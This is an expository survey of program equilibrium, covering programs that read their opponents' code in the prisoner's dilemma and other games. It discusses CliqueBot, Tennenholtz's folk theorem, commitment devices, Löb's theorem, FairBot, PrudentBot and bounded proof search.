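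Making the agent uncertain of its own action does not reliably help. An agent might expect to take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and so expect that path to go badly. It then always goes left, regardless of where the paths lead.

Another fix is exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries each action at random and learns from the results. An agent that takes the 5 dollars 2% of the time gets 9.90 on average instead of 10. The loss can be much larger if a random action is irreversible, such as the agent shutting itself off.

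Exploration can also mislead an agent if others read its code. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with any program that defects at most 1% of the time. The agent's rare defections earn 3 instead of 2, so defecting looks better. If the agent then always defects, the opponent defects too and the agent gets 0.

Garrabrant discusses a different repair, the chicken rule, in comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). Under this rule, whenever the agent proves that it will take one action, it takes another. Suppose the agent could prove P. P implies that taking 10 gives 0, but the world's code shows that it gives 10, so the agent could also prove that it will not take 10. It would then take 10, which would make P false. A proof system that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove P.

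The rule works if the agent also finds the simple consequences of everything it proves. Otherwise, Garrabrant warns, a limited search might miss "I take 5" but find "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use that to complete the misleading proof. Ignoring proofs about the agent's own action is not enough. In one of his examples, the agent has an identical twin, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can then prove that its twin takes 5, and the same problem returns.

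### More time than the opponent

In a game between two programs, the simplest way to avoid endless mutual simulation is to give one program more time than the other. Suppose the rules allow the opponent 1,000 steps and the reader 100,000, and simulating one step takes ten steps. The reader can simulate the opponent's entire run in at most 10,000 steps. This lets it predict the move the opponent makes after failing to finish its own simulation of the reader. In matching pennies, the reader wins every time.

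Only one side can have this advantage. Fallenstein and colleagues note that this holds even with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will stop. A program with the oracle can predict a program without it, but in general cannot predict another program that has it.

The advantage of being able to simulate an opponent can also be a handicap, as in the paradox of omniscience. In Chicken, an opponent with too little time to simulate the reader can go straight by default, and the reader, foreseeing this, has to swerve.

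### A default move

The rules could instead assign a default move to any program that never returns one. If both default moves in matching pennies are heads, Copy wins against every opponent. When the opponent's program returns a move against Copy, Copy shows the same side. If it never returns one, neither does Copy, and the referee gives both players heads. D no longer defeats the matcher, because Copy does not always return a move. If the two default moves are different, Oppose wins every time.

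This works in other games too. If a player's default move is a best response to the other player's default, that player has a program that always plays a best response. It runs the opponent's program and plays the best response to the result. In this sense, the rule about faulty programs can determine who controls the game. Under Tennenholtz's rule, faulty programs, including those that run forever, get a very bad payoff.

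A real referee cannot wait forever, and no program can decide in every case whether another will stop. The referee therefore needs a time limit, so the programs again compete over running time. Copy takes slightly longer than the program it runs, so an opponent that shows tails just before the deadline beats it.

The limit can also be part of the programs themselves. Suppose Copy and Oppose each allow a fixed number of levels of simulation, allow one fewer in each nested run, and show heads when none remain.

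| Levels for each program | Copy shows | Oppose shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads | Copy |
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Oppose |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Copy |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Oppose |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Copy |

Both programs now stop, but the winner depends only on whether the number of levels is odd or even. If one program has one more level than the other, it predicts the other correctly and wins. If Copy has two more levels than Oppose, it wins in only half the cases, because it simulates a version of Oppose that looks one level further than the real one. A default move therefore guarantees that a program gives an answer, but its prediction may still be wrong. Programs can also stop their simulations at random, which works much better in games where both players want to cooperate.

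### Randomising with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the contradiction by letting some answers be random. They define an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p.

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
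- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 - q. If 1 - q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make 1 - q equal to 0. If 1 - q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which would make 1 - q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2, and the program returns 0 and 1 with equal probability.

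In matching pennies, each player can ask the oracle which side has the higher expected payoff. The matcher shows heads if the opponent is more likely to show heads, and the opponent shows heads if the matcher is more likely to show tails. Neither can favour one side without contradiction, so both show heads with probability 1/2, and the expected payoff is 0. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle.

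The players are now consistent, but they have lost most of the benefit of reading. The matcher no longer wins every time, because it can't predict the oracle's random answers. In Chicken, the choice of oracle determines which driver swerves. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players defect and get 0 each, because each treats the other's move as fixed when comparing its own actions.

The oracle is also a mathematical object rather than a working program. Fallenstein and colleagues show how solving an ordinary game gives suitable answers to a finite set of questions about programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times. For the program that contradicts its own prediction, this game has three players. But Prasad (2009) proves in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that no algorithm can compute a Nash equilibrium for every finite game with computable payoffs, even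 though each such game has an equilibrium in computable strategies.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, in this case for learning agents. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. The paper's agents instead consider possible universes that include themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles allow several such agents to make consistent predictions about each other.

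These agents do not need to read each other's code. They learn from experience how similar they are to others, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability r. At the standard payoffs, its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2r - (1 - r) = 3r - 1

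defect: 0 · r + 3(1 - r) = 3 - 3r.

Cooperation is better when r is greater than 2/3. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so the agent cooperates, whereas the players in *Reflective Oracles* would defect. The oracle makes consistent predictions possible in both cases, but the results differ because the agents use those predictions differently.

Philosophers disagree about this way of choosing. The agent's choice is evidence about the other player's move but does not cause it. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, so it recommends defection even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for agents that count such evidence, and prove that their agents come close to playing these equilibria if the true universe is among those the agents consider. They use reflective oracles to meet this condition for a class that includes all computable universes, so the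 guarantee applies to idealised agents, not to programs that anyone can run.

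## Writing a program that compares source code, and the outcomes it can hold in place

A program can compare its opponent's code with its own, character by character, without predicting what the opponent's code will do. Neither program has to run the other, so they avoid the endless regress.

### The program game and its equilibria

Each player i submits a program p_i, which returns either a single move in the base game or a probability for each move, in which case a referee draws the move. Player i's average payoff is U_i(p₁, …, p_n). The programs form a program equilibrium if no player i can get more than U_i(p₁, …, p_n) by switching to another allowed program while the other programs stay the same.

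The programmers submit their programs at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each program can read all the submitted code, so it can respond to code that its programmer never saw. In Tennenholtz's version, the referee tosses any coins after the programs have finished, so a program can't predict the results as it could in a strictly closed game.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

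The best-known program of this kind is CliqueBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. If one author submits any other program instead, the remaining CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so the other program gets 0 if it defects and -1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither author gains by changing their program, and the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

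Defection is still the best response to any fixed move. But an author who replaces CliqueBot with another program also changes the opponent's move from cooperation to defection, so the author can't get the 3 points for defecting on a cooperator. CliqueBot is safe to submit in this game because it cooperates only with a program that cooperates in return. It therefore never gets less than 0, the most a player can guarantee.

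R. P. McAfee described a program that compares source code in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the idea independently and learned of McAfee's work just before publication. The paper includes a complete BASIC program that recognises its own code. Its first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 hold the same text as data, and the last line is END. The program goes through the stored text twice. It first checks the opponent's first 18 lines against the stored lines, then puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and checks the next 18. Like a quine, it avoids storing a full copy of itself by using one piece of text twice.

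Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of a program that always defects and five copies of a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Every program plays every other once. With the standard payoffs, each defector gets a total of 0. Each cooperator also gets 0 against the defectors, but it gets 2 against each of the four other cooperators, for a total of 8.

In 1998, the economist Ariel Rubinstein compared CliqueBot's rule with two other reasons for cooperating. A player might cooperate if and only if the opponent does, but when both players use this rule, it doesn't determine whether they cooperate or defect. A player might also cooperate because the opponent would otherwise defect, but then it has to know how the opponent's intentions depend on its own move. Cooperating if and only if the opponent is the same kind of player avoids both problems, because a program can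 check what kind of player the opponent is by reading its source code. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper defined program equilibrium and extended the idea to other games and any number of players.

### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, players can keep an agreement in place by using later rounds to punish anyone who breaks it. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because they were common knowledge in the field before anyone published them. In a program game, the punishment can come in the same round as the breach, because the breach is visible in the offender's code.

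Tennenholtz's theorem applies to any finite base game. If each player has a strategy, randomised or not, and together these strategies give every player i at least their punishment payoff v_i on average, then there is a program equilibrium in which the players play exactly these strategies.

In the proof, all the players submit the same program. It contains each player's part in the agreed play and, for each player j, the strategies the others can use to hold j to v_j. When it runs for player i, it does the following.

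1. Go through the other players in order and compare their code with this code.
2. If player j's code is different, play i's part in the punishment of j and stop.
3. If all the code is the same, play i's part in the agreed strategies.

If everyone submits this program, every comparison finds a match and the players follow the agreement. If player j alone submits something else, all the others detect the difference and punish j. Player j then gets at most v_j, whatever j's program does, and this is no more than j would have received under the agreement. So no player can gain by changing programs alone, which completes the proof.

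In Chicken, the punishment payoff is 2, so the theorem applies to the outcome in which both drivers swerve and each get 3. The program swerves against a copy and goes straight against anything else. In the paradox of omniscience, the ordinary driver got 4 by committing to go straight, but against this program the same commitment leads to a crash and a payoff of 1.

With two players, no program equilibrium can give a player less than their punishment payoff v_i. By von Neumann's theorem, each player has a fixed mixture of moves that earns at least v_i on average against anything the opponent does. A program that always returns this mixture therefore earns at least v_i, however the opponent's program responds to its text. This argument fails with three or more players, because the others can coordinate their reply to the exact mixture they read. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters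 and Szentes, 2009) points out that Tennenholtz's theorem does not rule out equilibria in which some players get less than their punishment payoffs.

### An unequal agreement

The agreed strategies need not treat the players equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability p. Their average payoffs are

player 1: 2p + 3(1 - p) = 3 - p

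player 2: 2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1.

If p = 0.4, player 1 gets 2.6 and player 2 gets 0.2. Both are above the punishment payoff of 0, so the theorem applies. The program defects if the other player's code differs from its own. If the code is the same, it cooperates 40% of the time when it runs for player 1 and always when it runs for player 2. Player 2 gets very little, but would get at most 0 by submitting any other program.

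Now suppose the players submit their programs in turn, and player 2 sees player 1's program before choosing. If player 1 submits this program, player 2 can copy it and get 0.2, or submit something else and get at most 0, so player 2 copies it. Player 1 has dictated the outcome and could have demanded slightly more, because any p above 1/3 leaves player 2 with a positive payoff. Player 1 can therefore get almost 3 - 1/3, or about 2.67. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who goes first with a program that always makes the same move gets 0. Player 1's whole advantage comes from going first with a program that will later read player 2's code.

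If the programmers submit at the same time, each can make such a demand. Let A be the program that favours player 1, let B be the same program with the roles reversed, and let C be CliqueBot, which gives both players a payoff of 2. Any two different programs of these three defect against each other.

| | Player 2 submits A | Player 2 submits B | Player 2 submits C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits A** | 2.6, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
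| **Player 1 submits B** | 0, 0 | 0.2, 2.6 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 submits C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If each player submits the program that favours them, both get 0. This is not an equilibrium, since either would have done better to copy the other's program, but neither could see the other's program before submitting their own. All three pairs of matching programs are equilibria. In another equilibrium, the players randomise over all three programs. Each submits the program that favours them about 85% of the time, their programs differ about 88% of the time, and each gets only 0.17 on average.

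### Commitment devices and shared lotteries

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) replaces programs with the more general idea of a commitment device, which is anything that chooses a player's move in response to the opponent's device, such as a lawyer, a contract or an advertisement. The response has to depend on the device rather than on the move it produces. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other. If the promise refers to the price the other shop finally charges, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If it refers to the advertised price, both shops charge $450.

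Kalai and colleagues also let every player refuse to commit and choose a move privately, so the commitments are voluntary. In their example, a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, each side can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other side does.

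Their theorem also allows agreements that depend on a shared lottery. In the following game, two players compete for a prize.

| | Fight | Give up |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Give up** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The fairest good arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who wins, which gives each player an average of 5. Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this, because the referee draws each player's move separately. If each player gives up with probability x, each gets 2(1 - x)² + 10x(1 - x) on average. This is highest at x = 3/8, where it equals 3.125. It falls short of 5 because the players sometimes both fight or both give up.

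Kalai and colleagues solve this problem by having each author put a random number between 0 and 1 into their device. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. Player 1 wins the prize if the result is below 1/2, and player 2 wins it otherwise. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so player 1 wins. If either author picks a number evenly at random, the result is evenly random too, so the other author cannot influence the odds. The devices compare only the agreed plan, since the numbers will differ.

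If the plans differ, each device plays a fallback move that its author also chose at random. Kalai and colleagues do not allow devices that respond to the opponent's fallback move. Without this restriction, a program in an open program game could read the fallback move in its opponent's code and avoid the punishment.

Devices can also pass on private information. In another of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people have to meet there to dig it up. They live in two of these places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they cannot communicate, they find it at most two thirds of the time. With devices, they always find it. A person with the treasure at home submits a "stubborn" device, which stays there. Otherwise, the person submits a "flexible" device, which goes to the opponent's home if the opponent's device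 is stubborn and to the third place if it is also flexible.

### Contracts that refer to each other

A contract may need to specify cooperation with a contract like itself, which seems to require an endless description. Peters and Szentes (2012) avoid this by giving every possible text its own whole number, called a Gödel number. A contract can then refer to another contract, or to itself, by number.

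One can build a contract that refers to itself from a template with a gap x: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text you get by taking text number x and putting x in its gap. Otherwise, defect." Putting the template's own number in the gap produces a contract that describes its own text. The same method works for a group of different contracts that refer to each other, so the players need not all sign the same text.

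In their model, a contract can also leave several moves open, and the players choose among them after reading all the contracts. A player who leaves every move open can therefore choose the best response, which guarantees at least their punishment payoff. This fills the gap in Tennenholtz's result for any number of players. If players cannot randomise, an outcome is possible in equilibrium exactly when every player gets at least the punishment payoff for unrandomised moves.

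Peters and Szentes are mainly interested in players with private information, for whom contracts can achieve less than a central organiser could. Celik and Peters explain in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that other work on this case restricts which contracts the players can sign. Peters and Szentes instead allow any contract that can be written in finite text. Some of these contracts cannot be turned into programs. For example, a contract may require cooperation with any contract that describes a certain function, however it is worded, but no program can check in every case whether a contract describes that function.

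### Paying for computing time

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program, including those with loops, which Tennenholtz bans, but reduces a program's payoff the longer it runs. If a program takes t steps, its payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. A program that never returns a move gets 0, and all payoffs in the base game must be at least 0.

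This lets a program punish by simulation. If the opponent's code differs from what the agreement requires, the program runs that code to find the opponent's move, then plays the reply that hurts the opponent most. An opponent that tries to simulate the program in return never finishes and gets 0. With a shared lottery like the one above, players can come as close as they like to any outcome that gives each of them more than their punishment payoff, provided that computing reduces payoffs by a small enough amount.

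The method also works in a game with no ordinary equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 100, and if they tie, each gets 50. Whatever one player does, the other can gain by naming larger numbers. Fortnow's program names 1 if the opponent is following the same program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher than the result. Two players who use Fortnow's program get almost 50 each, and if one switches to a different program, that player gets 0.

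Discounting payoffs for computation time also makes perfect play unattractive in hard games. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, and sets the discount factor δ at 1 - 10⁻¹². After about 4.6 trillion steps, even a win is worth less than resigning immediately, so a player gains nothing by searching the whole game.

### When a space breaks the agreement

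Howard noticed that an extra space in one line turns CliqueBot into a different program. The two versions defect against each other although they follow the same rule. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives another example, in which one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

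The harm from a failed match depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that fail to match get 0 each, the same as if they had read no code. In Chicken, both programs respond to the mismatch by going straight, and they crash. An author who is unsure of the opponent's exact wording can therefore safely submit a copy-checking program in the prisoner's dilemma, but takes a serious risk by doing so in Chicken.

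The programmers can avoid the problem by agreeing on the text in advance. For example, one can send the other a file and ask them to submit it unchanged. Oesterheld notes that agreeing is harder if they write long programs independently or at different times.

A program can also compare less of the code. It could remove all spaces before comparing, which would deal with Howard's example but not Oesterheld's. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma, so the programs could differ elsewhere. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs.

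A program that compares source code can't simply be extended to cooperate with every program that behaves the same way, because no program can decide in every case whether two others do, as *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) points out. Programs that run their opponents, or search for proofs about them, can still maintain many agreements when the wording of the code changes.

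### Choosing among the equilibria

The folk theorem also allows very bad outcomes. In the number game, both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. Suppose both submit a program that writes 1 against a copy of itself and 10 against anything else. Each gets $1, and they leave $8 unclaimed. Without programs, either player could take the extra money by writing 9. Here, if one player switches to a different program, the other's program writes 10 and the player who switched gets nothing, so the wasteful outcome is an equilibrium.

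Kalai and colleagues accept that the number of equilibria is a problem, but argue that talking first can help. They compare the programs to contracts in an estate agent's office, where a sale goes ahead only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but in practice they discuss it and usually agree on one. This could work in the number game because both players would rather submit the program that writes 5 against a copy, so neither has a reason to mislead the other about which of the two programs they will submit. Talking is less likely to settle the choice between programs A and B, because each player prefers a different one.

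A bad agreement can be hard to leave without discussion. Suppose programs in a large population meet in random pairs to play the number game. A share x of them write 5 against a copy, and the rest write 1 against a copy. Both kinds write 10 against anything else. The first kind earns 5x on average and the second earns 1 - x. The first kind therefore earns more only if x is above 1/6, so if only a few authors switch to it, they will lose money.

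Another approach is to limit the commitments players can make. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that someone who designs the rules for making commitments can always achieve an efficient outcome. This would prevent the waste in the number game, but it would not guarantee fairness. The split of 2.6 and 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma is also efficient, because player 2 can get more only if player 1 gets less.

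*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) instead changes the definition of equilibrium. Its players assume that whatever they chose, the others would have predicted it correctly. The method repeatedly removes every outcome that gives some player less than they could guarantee themselves among the remaining outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 0 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where one player gets -1. In the two outcomes that remain, cooperating guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

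This method leaves at most one outcome, which is always efficient. Sometimes it leaves none, as in Chicken. There, the first step removes only the crash. Among the remaining outcomes, going straight guarantees each driver 4, but no outcome gives 4 to both.

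## Writing a program that searches for proofs about its opponent

A program can avoid CliqueBot's sensitivity to wording by reasoning about what its opponent will do instead of how the code is written. No program can predict every opponent, but a program can search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A statement about programs, such as "Program X cooperates when it receives the code of program Y", can be written as a statement about numbers, because a program's code can serve as a number and each step of its run as a calculation. If X does cooperate, PA can prove it, because the proof can follow the run step by step.

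Proofs are also text, so PA can express statements about them. For any statement φ, the formula □φ means "PA has a proof of φ" and can appear inside PA's own proofs. PA ⊢ φ also means that PA has a proof of φ, but it is a statement made outside PA.

Mathematicians take it that PA proves only true statements. If so, □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") holds for every φ, and one might expect PA to be able to prove this about itself. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway:

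if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

For example, let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, so it means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it could also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

One can also use the theorem to show that a statement φ has a proof, by proving in PA that φ is true if it has a proof. The argument uses the statement Ψ, "if Ψ has a proof, then φ is true", which refers to itself in the same way as a quine.

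1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if Ψ has a proof, then φ is true", because that is what Ψ says.
2. PA can also check the proof of Ψ, so it proves "Ψ has a proof". Together with step 1, this gives a proof of φ.
3. By assumption, a proof of φ makes φ true. So if Ψ has a proof, φ is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is Ψ itself, and the steps so far all work inside PA. So Ψ has a proof.
5. By step 3, φ is true, and this whole argument is a proof of it in PA.

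### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses this program and several related ones. This version of FairBot is idealised, because no real program can finish searching infinitely many proofs and then defect if it finds none. LaVictoire and colleagues describe such programs as using an oracle to determine whether a proof exists.

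FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate.

The result is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, when asked about a version of this match, all got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft.

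Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two programs need not have the same code. PA proves each of the following lines.

| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
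| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Joins line 3 to line 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ |

PA therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate, so both searches succeed and both programs do cooperate. The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot defects when its search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search for a proof in PA fails.

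No opponent can exploit FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates, and PA proves only true statements, so an opponent never gets the payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator. Two FairBots get 2 each, and neither author can do better by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

This equilibrium is much less fragile than CliqueBot's. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that their proof systems can also differ, and even contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", because the argument uses only what the two systems have in common. But FairBot and CliqueBot do not cooperate, because CliqueBot defects against any code other than its own.

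### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, but it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass both tests. Each entry in the table is the row program's payoff.

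| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Among these four programs, none does better than PrudentBot against any opponent.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so this in turn requires a proof that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. A system stronger than PA+1 would let it cooperate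 with more programs without putting it at risk.

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot is wrong to cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't. The virus is in effect cooperating, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends in return. A programmer who did want to be kind to CooperateBot would have different payoffs to begin with.

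### Computing the outcomes with modal logic

The rules of FairBot and PrudentBot mention only what is provable about certain moves. This makes it possible to calculate how they play without searching for any proofs. The calculation uses Gödel–Löb logic, a modal logic that adds the symbol □ to ordinary true-or-false logic. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", shorten the programs' names to their initials, and write Con for "PA is consistent". The two rules are then

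FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) and □(Con → not X(DB)).

The last part of PrudentBot's rule expresses the PA+1 test, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency.

Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if its rule has this form, with every mention of a move inside a □. The rule may refer to the opponent's moves against simpler modal agents, as PrudentBot's rule refers to the opponent's move against DefectBot. When two modal agents meet, their rules have exactly one solution. Rules without the □ may have no solution, as with Copy and Oppose in matching pennies, or several, as with two programs that copy each other.

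To find the solution, one works out each program's move at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, and Con, the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof, is false. The moves stop changing after finitely many levels, and the final move is the one the program makes. The table gives the move of the program named first.

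| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot with PA for both tests, against FairBot | C | D | D | D |

FairBot, for example, cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable. "DefectBot cooperates" is false at level 0, so it does not count as provable from level 1 on, and FairBot defects at those levels. In the last row, the weakened PrudentBot defects against FairBot because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. In the ordinary PrudentBot, the condition Con removes level 0 from the test. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this kind of calculation for any two modal agents.

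Modal logic also shows why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. Suppose a modal agent's move depends only on how its opponent plays against it, and the agent provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The agent's rule gives the same result for both opponents, so the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

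No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. A modal agent called TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. The agents in the WaitFairBot family resemble FairBot, but only a system much stronger than PA can prove that they cooperate. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the more extreme members of this family.

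### Searches with a length limit

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch studied a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Löb's theorem does not determine what two such programs do against each other, because the proof it guarantees may be longer than k characters.

Critch's bounded version of the theorem deals with this. In a slightly simplified form, it concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some threshold,

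□ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then there is another threshold above which p(k) always has a proof of at most k characters.

The proof fits within the limit because a single general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number into the argument, and even a limit of one billion has just 30 binary digits. The limit therefore grows much faster than the proof as k increases.

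For two copies of the limited FairBot, p(k) is the statement that the program with limit k cooperates with its copy. If this statement has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The copies therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends this to pairs of different programs by raising the limit for opponents with longer code. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within such a limit will cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough.

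In July 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a list of open problems for Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*. Critch then corrected one of the theorem's conditions, and Duclaux and colleagues have since given a computer-checked proof of a version strong enough for the results below.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the limited FairBot with its mirror image. Duclaux and colleagues call them DupocBot and CupodBot.

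- DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it defects.
- CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise, it cooperates.

The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponents. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets -1, because even the obvious proof that DefectBot defects is longer than ten characters. With k = 1 billion, it finds the proof and defects.

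If the limit is high enough, two DupocBots cooperate and get 2 each, while two CupodBots defect and get 0 each, even though CupodBot looks friendlier. CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never defects against a cooperator, whereas DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Two CupodBots defect because a proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, and the bounded theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what two DupocBots would do, around 95% predicted that they would defect.

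They see a lesson for organisations that open their internal rules to each other. Two organisations might be cooperating only because neither knows enough to predict that the other will defect. Once each can read the other's rules, each may predict defection and defect in response, making both predictions true. Before opening up, the organisations would do better to adopt DupocBot's policy of cooperating once they have confirmed that the other side will.

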